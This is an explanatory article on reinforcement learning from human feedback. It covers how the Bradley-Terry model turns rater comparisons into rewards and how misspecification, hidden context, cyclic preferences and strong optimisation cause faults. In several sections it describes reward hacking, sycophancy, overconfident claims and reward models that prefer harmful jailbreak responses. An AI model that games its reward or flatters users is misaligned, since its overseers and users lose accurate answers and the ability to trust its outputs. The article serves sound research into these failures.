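# Which failures of RLHF come from a wrong model of human preferences

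## How RLHF turns human comparisons into a single score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers in pairs, and a second network learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. Developers adopted the method because qualities such as helpfulness and tact are hard to define, but most people can say which of two replies is more helpful or tactful.

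The scores depend on a rule that relates them to human choices. Most RLHF systems use the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, and human choices depart from it in several ways. RLHF-trained models also show recurrent faults, including padding and flattery. The rule may not cause these faults, since raters who enjoy flattery could produce a flattering model under any rule.

RLHF in roughly its present form dates from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 of these choices in less than an hour, though nobody had written a reward for backflips.

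### From prompts to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) documents the pipeline behind InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, including the numbers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still describes the same order of stages as standard.

OpenAI took most of its prompts from what customers had typed into an earlier version of the model, and contractors wrote the rest. The contractors also wrote model answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model then produced several answers to each new prompt, and the contractors ranked four to nine of them at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs of answers. The ranking dataset covered 33,000 prompts.

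OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 raters, the people who say which answer is better. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They hadn't written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted. Their instructions also changed. OpenAI told them to prioritize helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

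Each comparison carries very little information. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many models. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. It is correct, and it is also longer and more cautious than the first, but the label doesn't show which of these properties decided the choice.

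OpenAI fitted a reward model to these labels. The reward model was a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It predicted the choices of the raters who supplied its training labels 72.4% of the time and those of other raters 69.6% of the time, close to the rate at which the raters agreed with each other. In the last stage, the language model, now called the policy, generated answers to 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored these answers, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) made high-scoring answers more probable. This stage used no human labels. OpenAI could collect new comparisons on the improved policy and repeat the cycle, but most of its comparisons came from the earlier, imitation-trained models, so the reward model scored many answers unlike those it was fitted on.

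### The Bradley-Terry formula and the loss

To get from choices to numbers, designers need an assumption about how the hidden value of an answer leads to a choice. Such an assumption is a preference model. The Bradley-Terry model puts it this way:

P(A beats B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, and r(x, A) is the score of A. The logistic function σ converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that A is preferred to B. Equal scores give 50%, while a lead of one point for A gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. The lead equals the log-odds that A is preferred, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability that A is preferred and the probability that B is. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the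 difference between two players' ratings estimates the probability that one beats the other.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the model of a noisy rater from which the formula follows. Every answer has a true value, the rater perceives that value with a random error added, and the rater picks whichever answer seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the model gives exactly the logistic function. The model therefore treats disagreement between two raters as random error in how they perceive the same true values.

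Fitting the reward model means finding scores under which the observed choices are as probable as possible. Training does this by lowering the cross-entropy loss:

loss = − average of log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss on a comparison is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. When many raters judge the same pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability that A is chosen equals the share of raters who chose it. If 73% chose A, for example, the loss is lowest when A scores one point higher. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding five points to every answer to a prompt doesn't change the loss, and the data can't determine an absolute level. OpenAI set the zero point by convention, giving the contractors' own answers an average score of 0.

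### What the policy does with the score

The last stage maximises the reward minus a penalty for distance from the starting point:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

In this expression, π is the policy, y is its answer to prompt x, and π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from which training began. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's answers. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from π_ref. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, justify this penalty on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it was trained on, and that without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

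This problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy, π_opt, takes the reference probability of each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. PPO only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows how sensitive the result is to β. Take two answers that the reference policy writes equally often, with scores one point apart. At β = 1 the optimal policy writes the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as often, which matches the raters' own odds of 73 to 27. At β = 0.5 the factor is 7.4, and at β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn for this reason that errors which look minor in the scores can become large in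 the policy. (They write β for the inverse quantity, so their large β is a small one in the formula above.)

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which solves the last formula for the reward, giving r = β log(π / π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels Z and leaves a loss that trains the policy directly on the comparisons. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that DPO and RLHF arrive at the same policy in the ideal case.

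### What the formula assumes about people

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one number can capture the whole value of an answer. A reader might be torn between two wedding toasts, one funny and one touching. If someone fixes a clumsy phrase in the funny toast, the reader will prefer the new version to the original almost every time, but may still be torn between it and the touching one. Bradley-Terry can't represent this. If the corrected toast scores three points above the original, and the original ties with the touching toast, the corrected toast must beat the touching one 95% of the time. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* let raters mark two clips as incomparable and left those pairs out of the data, which avoids the problem but doesn't solve it.

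The model also assumes that preferences are transitive, so if people usually prefer A to B and B to C, they should prefer A to C even more often. Preferences may instead be cyclic. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives an example in which apple beats banana, banana beats cherry, and cherry beats apple. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, explain that such cycles arise when different attributes decide different comparisons. For example, sweetness might decide one pair and ease of eating the next. According to *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), researchers have long studied how often a single person's preferences are cyclic.

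Another assumption is that only the gap in scores determines how likely raters are to choose the better answer, and that mistakes vanish as the gap widens. But people who know which answer is better still sometimes click the wrong button. To allow for this, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time however wide the gap, which caps the probability of the right choice at 95%.

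Finally, the scores must be the same for every rater and every occasion. But a beginner welcomes an explanation that a specialist finds tedious, and the specialist may welcome a similar explanation of an unfamiliar subject. Kaufmann and colleagues add that fatigue, question order and task wording can affect answers, and cite evidence that people often construct a preference only when asked for one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the result of pooling comparisons depends on the rule used to combine people's preferences, so it is not a neutral "human preference", and that DPO has the same problem.

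### Three defects under one name

Researchers call a preference model misspecified when it does not fit the way people choose, and the word covers three defects with different consequences.

The mildest error is a wrong link function, the curve that turns a gap in scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another. Bradley-Terry assumes a logistic curve, but raters who slip 10% of the time follow a flatter one. The damage is limited. Halpern and colleagues restate a theorem that, with unlimited comparisons and scores that can be set independently for each answer, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks answers by their average chance of beating a randomly drawn rival (the Borda count of voting theory). If the true curve also rises with the gap, the better answer still has the higher average, so the ranking is still correct. But the gaps between scores are wrong, and the optimal policy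 depends exponentially on those gaps.

The problem is more serious when no single score can rank the answers in line with people's choices. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers, in which b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% and c beats b 64%. These preferences form a cycle, so changing the curve that turns score differences into probabilities can't fix the mismatch. The fourth answer, a, is almost level with b, so Bradley-Terry would predict that a also beats d about 98% of the time, but in the example it does so only 13% of the time. The best fit can even reverse a preference between groups of answers. Averaged over pairs with one answer from each group, the log-odds of the true choices favour a and b over c and d, yet the average fitted reward is higher for c and d. The numbers are invented to prove that this can happen, so they can't be used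 to estimate how often it does. A general pairwise model, which predicts each comparison directly instead of scoring each answer, could represent all six probabilities.

The third defect is hidden context, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define as any information that affects the raters' choices but that the reward model does not receive. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which most harms the students who need it.

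A Bradley-Terry model can fit comparison data perfectly while missing context that determines people's preferences. Suppose that 80% of customers always prefer the answer without the grant and 20% always prefer the answer with it. Scoring the answer without the grant 1.39 points higher reproduces the 80–20 split exactly. The data would look the same if every customer wavered, choosing the answer without the grant four times in five. Halpern and colleagues call Bradley-Terry correctly specified whenever some score reproduces the choice probabilities, so this fit meets their standard. But the score leaves out the context that determines which answer is right, so omitted context should count as misspecification in its own right.

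In other cases, hidden context is visible in the comparisons because it creates cycles. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but a two-to-one majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) discusses this situation, known as the Condorcet paradox. The Bradley-Terry model fits these votes best by giving all three answers the same score.

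A bias that all raters share, usually called label bias, is a different problem. If everyone overrates long answers in the same way, Bradley-Terry may describe their choices exactly, and the reward model will learn to overrate long answers too. The line between the two problems is not sharp, since Siththaranjan and colleagues also model some human irrationality as hidden context, but the distinction matters when someone tries to fix a failure.

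### Five faults and why their cause matters

Five faults of RLHF-trained models come up again and again:

- They write longer answers than the question needs, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a rater may prefer a longer response because it appears more helpful.
- They break answers into lists, headings and bold text where a plain paragraph would serve.
- They are sycophantic, which means that they side with the user's stated beliefs even when these are false.
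- They state doubtful claims with too much assurance, a manner that, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, raters tend to favour over factual accuracy because accuracy is hard to check without outside help.
- They neglect minority preferences, as the admissions chatbot does when it drops the grant.

Any of these failures could come from the preference model, the raters' judgements, the fitting of the score or the optimisation against it, and a remedy for one cause can be useless against another. For example, if raters prefer padded answers, a more flexible preference model will learn that preference more exactly, so the fix has to start with the raters or their instructions. If raters are indifferent to length, and the reward model learned to favour it because the longer answers in its data happened to be better, then comparisons that vary only length should help. A score that is sound for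 ordinary answers and fails only on extreme ones calls for a larger β. But if half the raters wanted detail and half wanted brevity, more comparisons of the same kind would only measure the wrong average more precisely, and the reward model would need information about who is asking.

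## How to tell which part of the pipeline caused a failure

A researcher can test whether the preference model causes a fault by replacing that model with one that fits the same rater choices exactly, then retraining the policy. If the fault disappears, the preference model caused it; otherwise, the cause lies elsewhere.

To fit exactly, the replacement has to account for everything the choices depend on, including hidden context, so it has to match each rater's choices on each occasion.

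The test also needs a way to train a policy on choices that no single score can reproduce. Liu and colleagues describe a suitable objective, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed:

average of Ψ(P(y beats y′ | x)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is an answer from the policy, y′ is an answer from the reference policy, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function of the probability that people prefer y to y′. If Ψ is the log-odds and people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the best policy is the one PPO and DPO are designed to find. A researcher can put the true choice probabilities into this objective while keeping β and the reference policy fixed. Where Bradley-Terry is right, the policy stays the same, so any change in the policy measures what the preference model got wrong.

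### Four possible sources

The preference model is one of four possible sources of a fault, and similar substitutions test the other three:

- To test the labels, replace the raters' choices with the ones the designers want, or the ones the raters would make with more time and information.
- To test the estimation of the score, keep the choices and the preference model but fit the score to unlimited comparisons, covering every kind of answer the policy might write.
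- To test the optimisation, keep the reward model and raise β, or draw fewer samples in best-of-N (which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward).

Estimation can fail even when every label is right. If the correct answer in every pair is also the longer one, a score that tracks length fits the data as well as a score that tracks correctness. Distinguishing the two requires pairs in which the correct answer is the shorter one. Kaufmann and colleagues report that current methods often learn such correlations instead of the actual causes of the feedback. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) write in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many reward functions may fit a dataset even with infinite training data.

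### When every rater leans towards length

Suppose every rater picks the longer of two answers 70% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fits this exactly, with a score gap of ln(7/3) = 0.847. Optimisation multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.847/β). If the reference policy produces both answers equally often, the trained policy produces the longer one 70% of the time at β = 1 and 99.98% of the time at β = 0.1.

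A general pairwise model would also predict 70%, so replacing Bradley-Terry would not change the policy. The bias towards long answers comes from the labels, not the preference model, and optimisation increases it. If the raters had been indifferent to length, the reward gap would have been zero and no value of β would have favoured long answers.

Whether the result is a fault depends on why the raters split 70–30. If the longer answer is better and raters overlook this 30% of the time, a policy that nearly always writes it is correct. If the short answer serves some needs better, the policy fails to meet those needs. Casper and colleagues draw a similar distinction. A model that is 90% sure the answer to a question is "yes" should always reply "probably", rather than "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth. But some preferences, such as a preference for gender balance, are about the overall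 mix of answers.

Optimisation can distort the mix of answers even when β = 1 and the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the policy's odds between two answers are then the reference policy's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. If the reference policy writes the long answer 80% of the time and raters prefer it 70% of the time, the odds become 4 × 7/3, or 9.3 to 1, and the long answer appears 90% of the time.

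Xiao and colleagues tested a remedy that changes only the last stage of the pipeline. They replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output on answers to which the reference policy gives at least a minimum probability. Their measure of the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B. The part of the mismatch that this change removed came from the optimisation objective. The rest could have several causes, since PPO only approximates the optimum.

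### When the purpose decides

Suppose that raters prefer the long answer 90% of the time when they want study notes, but only 30% of the time when a voice assistant will read the answer aloud. The two purposes are equally common, and the reward model's input doesn't include the purpose. Raters then prefer the long answer in 60% of the pooled comparisons, which Bradley-Terry fits with a reward gap (long minus short) of 0.405. If the input does include the purpose, the gap is 2.197 for study notes and −0.847 for reading aloud. The table shows how often the policy would write the long answer if the reference policy writes both equally often.

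| | Study notes | Reading aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Raters choose the long answer | 90% | 30% |
| Purpose unknown, β = 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Purpose known, β = 1 | 90% | 30% |
| Purpose unknown, β = 0.1 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Purpose known, β = 0.1 | almost 100% | 0.02% |

Leaving out the purpose reverses the predicted preference for answers read aloud. A larger β moves the policy back towards the reference policy's 50%, but never below it, so weaker optimisation reduces the damage but can't restore the right preference. A general pairwise model without the purpose would also predict 60%. Only adding the missing information removes the error, so this failure comes from the preference model, in the broad sense that includes omitted context.

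Splitting the comparisons by purpose would expose the problem, but only if someone had recorded the purpose. Casper and colleagues cite a proof that binary preferences can't identify a mixture of reward functions without additional context.

### Compressed objectives and biased choices

Two accounts of these failures differ on whether the cause is reducing complicated human aims to a simple score or the choices that the score records.

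Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose the Proxy Compression Hypothesis about reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. They argue that human aims depend on many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, and that an evaluator compresses these into a limited signal. Very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can then receive the same score.

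Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to three forces. Compression creates blind spots, where the score stays high while the true value falls. Optimisation pushes the policy into these blind spots because high scores are easier to reach there. The policy and the evaluator also adapt to each other during repeated training, which can entrench the blind spots. They attribute padding to "survivor features", which are simple traits, such as length, that stay in the score after compression removes subtler ones, such as conciseness. They explain sycophancy similarly, with agreement as the surviving trait. In support, they point out that DPO also exploits length, although it has no separate reward model.

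*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by contrast, calls sycophancy "a feature of the preference distribution". If raters favour answers that agree with the user, a reward model that learns to favour agreement represents their choices accurately. Optimisation can then amplify the bias, but does not create it. The argument also applies to other biases. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that raters tend to favour answers that are already likely under the base model, even among answers matched for correctness. A perfectly estimated reward can preserve this bias, and more data won't remove it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same reasoning to biases that come from shifts in the rater's state.

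Much of the disagreement comes from what each side compares the reward with. Wang and colleagues use what the developers want, so a reward fitted to biased choices is misspecified by definition. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* uses what the raters chose, so the same reward can be correctly specified. Both descriptions fit the raters who choose the longer response 70% of the time.

In that case, the counterfactual test favours the second account, because a preference model that fit the raters' choices exactly would still favour longer answers. Wang and colleagues also start their explanation of padding with the raters, who find complex answers hard to judge and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. DPO's length problem doesn't show which account is right, because DPO learns from the same kind of labels and keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. The compression account is stronger when the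 better answer depends on what the answer is for, because the raters' choices were sound in those cases and the score lost the information that explained them.

The Proxy Compression Hypothesis groups biased labels, omitted context and poor fitting together, although they need different remedies. The analysis in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* assumes unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, so it can't show that estimation errors contribute little in practice. The paper lists this among its limitations.

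### Why compression alone need not cause a failure

A single number is enough when a task needs only a ranking, as Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, which builds on the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. If the score equals the true reward plus a constant, every value is wrong but the ranking is perfect, so choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample can't systematically make the results worse. According to Wahi, the danger arises when information is missing or misvalued and an optimiser is able to exploit that.

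A bound in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) supports this. If the policy network can express the best policy for every reward the reward model can represent, the performance lost to a wrong reward is at most the largest error in the difference in reward between any two answers. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these differences, so it doesn't reduce performance.

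But a reward model that ranks single answers correctly can still give a worse policy a higher average score. Suppose three answers are truly worth 0, 1 and 10, and the reward model scores them 0, 9 and 10. A policy that writes the worst and best answers equally often has an average value of 5 and an average score of 5. Switching to the middle answer every time raises the average score to 9 but lowers the average value to 1.

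*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves how common this possibility is. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy's expected value can never lower the expected true reward. A proxy that leaves out terms of the true reward or ignores fine distinctions is usually hackable. If a policy may mix answers in any proportions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies the same way as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not that training will find it. In the example, an optimiser that reached the highest score would still find the best answer.

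### Sorting problems by stage

In their 2023 survey, Casper and colleagues sorted the problems of RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy, and added a group for problems of training the reward model and policy together. They also drew what they called a soft distinction between tractable problems, which better methods could address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which require something other than RLHF. For example, they classed choosing representative raters as tractable and representing a diverse society with one reward function as fundamental.

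The survey describes reward modelling as "doubly-misspecified", because even one person's values are hard to represent with a reward function, and a single function for everyone also leaves out the differences between people. It therefore treats omitted context and disagreement between people as defects of the model, separate from rater error.

However, a list of stages doesn't show which one caused a particular failure. The survey lists sycophancy under biased raters, under raters whom a model can mislead, and under the policy's incentives to seek power. Casper and colleagues said it was unclear how far RLHF caused sycophancy. Confident errors have two possible explanations. Raters may reward confidence directly, or confidence and correctness may go together in the starting model's answers, so that the reward model learns to score confident answers higher.

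Later reviews sometimes assign causes more firmly. Raheja and Pochhi give one cause for each failure in a table, tracing "length hacking" to reward model bias and recommending length normalisation. If the raters themselves favour length, however, the bias began with them, and the table lists only where it appeared.

### Why shares of blame need not add up

A single cause is often the wrong thing to look for, because causes can multiply each other's effects. The raters who lean towards length show this clearly. Suppose the designers want long and short answers equally often, as the reference policy already writes them. The policy would then write the long answer this often:

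| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters indifferent to length | 50% | 50% |
| Raters choose the long answer 70% of the time | 70% | 99.98% |

The fault is an excess of about 50 percentage points. Correcting the labels removes all 50, and weakening the optimisation removes 30. If we attribute to each cause whatever its removal would cure, the shares add up to 160% of the excess. Compared with the faultless case, biased labels alone add 20 points and strong optimisation alone adds none, so the other 30 points arise only when the two are combined.

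Two causes can also mask each other's effects. Suppose the longer answers in the data were also more accurate, and the reward model therefore adds another 0.847 points for length. At β = 0.1, removing either the raters' bias or the estimation error still leaves the long answer with a probability of 99.98%, so a researcher who changed one thing at a time might conclude that neither mattered.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, finds a similar dependence in an economic model of RLHF. Moving the policy towards a stable reward improves welfare if the reward matches true quality, but can amplify the reward's error if it doesn't. Casper and colleagues explain that when developers collect new comparisons from the trained policy for another round of training, overrated features become more common in the data and underrated ones disappear. Raters then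 have fewer chances to correct the mistake, so strong optimisation in one round causes poor estimation in the next.

These interactions make the usual check of a reward model unreliable. Casper and colleagues describe that check as training a policy on the reward and asking people to judge the results. Raters who like padding will approve of it both when they label the training data and when they judge the policy, so testing the labels requires an outside standard, such as checked facts. Testing the preference model requires the true choice probabilities, which can't be estimated from one judgement per pair. Simulated annotators can provide both the standard and the probabilities, because they label answers by a rule the experimenter knows.

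## What a single score does to judgements that depend on context or person

A theorist can also specify raters' choice probabilities and calculate the scores that Bradley-Terry fitting would produce from them. The result shows the effect of the preference model alone, without estimation errors or optimisation.

Siththaranjan and colleagues take this approach to hidden context. In their model, an answer a has a value u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, such as the rater's identity, the labelling instructions or the day of the week. Given z, the rater always picks the answer with the higher value, and tosses a coin if the values are equal. The data mix all the contexts together and show only an average:

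p(a, b) = share of contexts in which u(a, z) > u(b, z), with ties counting half

The Gumbel errors behind the Bradley-Terry formula are the special case in which hidden context acts as independent noise on each answer. A rater's expertise doesn't affect each answer independently, because it raises the value of all the technical answers together and lowers the value of all the introductory ones.

### Why the score follows the Borda count

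The Borda count of an answer is its average chance of beating an answer drawn at random from a pool of n answers:

B(a) = (1/n) · Σ_b p(a, b), with p(a, a) = 1/2

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by Borda count when context is hidden. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, freely adjustable scores, and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

The proof rests on the fact that, at the minimum of the loss, a tiny change in r(a) makes no difference. This requires

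Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b) = n · B(a)

The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for a, and the right side is the number it actually gets. The left side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every answer, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score. (The score of an answer that always wins would grow without limit. The proof allows for this with a small penalty on large scores, which leaves the order unchanged.)

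Real reward models don't meet these conditions exactly. InstructGPT's reward model used the same parameters for every prompt, and the contractors ranked at most nine answers at a time. The theorem also determines only the order of the scores, not the gaps between them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the result in a simulation with alternatives numbered from 0 to 1. Those below 0.8 were worth their own number. The rest were worth either twice their number or nothing, depending on a coin toss hidden from the reward model. The average value doesn't jump at 0.8, but the Borda count drops there from 0.9 to 0.45, because the higher alternatives lose to all the lower ones half the time. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average value.

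### What happens to strength of preference

Designers might prefer to rank answers by expected utility, which is an answer's average value over all contexts. The Borda count also averages over contexts, but it uses the answer's percentile rank in each context instead of its value. A rater who strongly prefers their first-choice answer therefore counts no more than one who barely prefers theirs.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers:

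| Answer | Value by context | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 in 60% of contexts, 0 in the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 in 90% of contexts, 1 in the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 in every context | 2 | 0.33 |

Answer a has the highest average value and beats each of the others 60% of the time. Answer b still gets the highest score, because it beats c 90% of the time.

The two rankings agree if the hidden part of the value is independent across answers and has the same distribution for each, as it might when raters simply misjudge quality. In general, though, no method can recover expected utility from choices alone. Suppose one answer is worth 0 to everyone and a second is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half. The second is better on average. If it were worth 1 and −3 instead, it would be worse on average, but raters would still split 50–50. A general pairwise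 model couldn't distinguish these cases either, because the choice data would be the same.

### Five voters and an irrelevant colour

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) describes five people choosing a favourite colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Under the Borda count, a colour earns one point each time a person ranks it above another colour, so red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, although three of the five people like blue best.

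Bradley-Terry fitting gives red a score 0.31 higher than blue, which implies that people choose red over blue 58% of the time, but they actually do so 40% of the time. Optimisation then magnifies the error. If the reference policy names the two colours equally often, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 names red about 21 times as often as blue.

Removing green reverses the result, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. With only those two to compare, blue wins 60% of the time and scores 0.41 points higher, so the optimal policy at β = 0.1 outputs blue about 58 times as often as red. Red was ahead before only because everyone preferred it to green, while two people preferred green to blue.

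Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They drew 2,048 comparisons from the simulated population, fitted a reward model to them and trained a policy with PPO. The policy named red almost every time when the data included all three colours, and blue almost every time when green was left out.

In ordinary RLHF, an answer's rivals are whatever the sampled model tends to write. If the two answers in a pair are drawn independently from that model, the proof of the Borda theorem still works, with each rival weighted by how often it appears. When red and blue are equally common, red gets the higher score only if green makes up more than a fifth of the draws. A developer could therefore reverse which of two answers the reward model scores higher by sampling from a different model.

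### When raters follow different instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied missing context in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A reward model trained on both sets doesn't receive the instruction that raters followed for each pair.

The researchers trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Each pair contained a safe response and a harmful one. The researchers also measured how often each reward model agreed with human judgements of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

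| Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward model trained on both sets preferred the harmful response about a quarter of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that mixing the two objectives is one cause of jailbreaks. They tested only the reward models, so the figures don't show how often a trained policy would give harmful answers.

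In the original data, most harmlessness prompts tried to provoke harmful behaviour, so a reward model could infer from the prompt which instruction the rater had followed. To hide this context, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the context is hidden. It also shows that a reward model can sometimes recover missing context from the prompt, which would make the damage smaller in practice.

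### What a cycle does to the score

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers, where the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability 2/3. The log-odds of each win are ln 2, or 0.69, so they add up to 2.08 around the cycle. Differences between scores always add up to zero around a cycle, so no set of scores can match all three probabilities.

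Each answer wins half of its comparisons on average, so the best fit gives all three the same score. The reward model then predicts 50% for every pair, and its loss is 0.057 higher per comparison than it would be using the true probabilities. The equal scores discard the information in the raters' choices without introducing a preference for length, formatting or any other surface feature.

In practice, chance can break the tie. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma on the same kind of cycle, and the policy settled on a single colour, green in the run they report. With 2,048 comparisons, chance typically separates two of the scores by about 0.06 points. At β = 0.1, that difference makes one colour 1.8 times as likely as another, and at β = 0.01, about 400 times as likely. A random tie-break would favour different answers in different training runs, so it can't explain why many models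 write answers that are too long. But if the raters also slightly prefer longer answers, that preference will decide the result.

When raters' preferences form an uneven cycle, the reward model favours one answer. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%, then A has the highest Borda count and gets the highest score. If A is also the longest answer, the reward model will favour the longer answer over C, even though raters preferred C to A.

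Preferences can also violate the Bradley-Terry formula without forming a cycle. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% and A beats C 75%. The order is consistent, but Bradley-Terry would require A to beat C 88% of the time. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this mismatch by adding up the log-odds around every triangle of answers, as in the example from Dong and colleagues, then averaging the squares of those sums. They prove that the result, which they call the triangle-curl, is zero exactly when some set of scores reproduces the choice probabilities, so it is positive in this example. According to Wills and colleagues, a larger network can reduce the error that comes from limited capacity, but it can't remove the error from this mismatch.

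Preferences can depend on hidden context even when the triangle-curl is zero. The Bradley-Terry model fitted the 80–20 split over the Pell Grant exactly, but it didn't capture which people held which preference.

### Splitting the loss into two parts

Most reward models convert the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compute the score from it. Two answers with the same embedding must therefore get the same score. Dong and colleagues use this fact to split the excess loss, which is how much a reward model's loss exceeds that of a predictor that uses the true probabilities.

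For any pair of answers, let p be the true probability that the first one wins and q the probability that the scores predict. Let m be the average of p over all pairs that the embedding can't tell apart from this one. The excess loss is the average of

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Since log(p/q) = log(p/m) + log(m/q), and the same holds for the second term, the expression splits in two. Among pairs that the embedding can't tell apart, m and q are constant and p averages to m, so m can replace p in the part that compares m with q. This gives

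excess loss = average of KL(p ‖ m) + average of KL(m ‖ q)

Dong and colleagues call KL(p ‖ m), averaged over pairs, the embedding loss. It measures the differences that the embedding erases between answers. The agreement cost, the average of KL(m ‖ q), measures how badly a single score fits the differences that remain.

In the three-answer cycle, the embedding loss and the agreement cost trade off. If the embedding distinguishes all three answers, the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is 0.057. If it merges the first and third answers, m is 1/2, because one of them beats the second answer two-thirds of the time and the other only one-third. Equal scores fit this perfectly, so the agreement cost falls to zero, but the embedding loss rises to 0.057 and the total stays the same.

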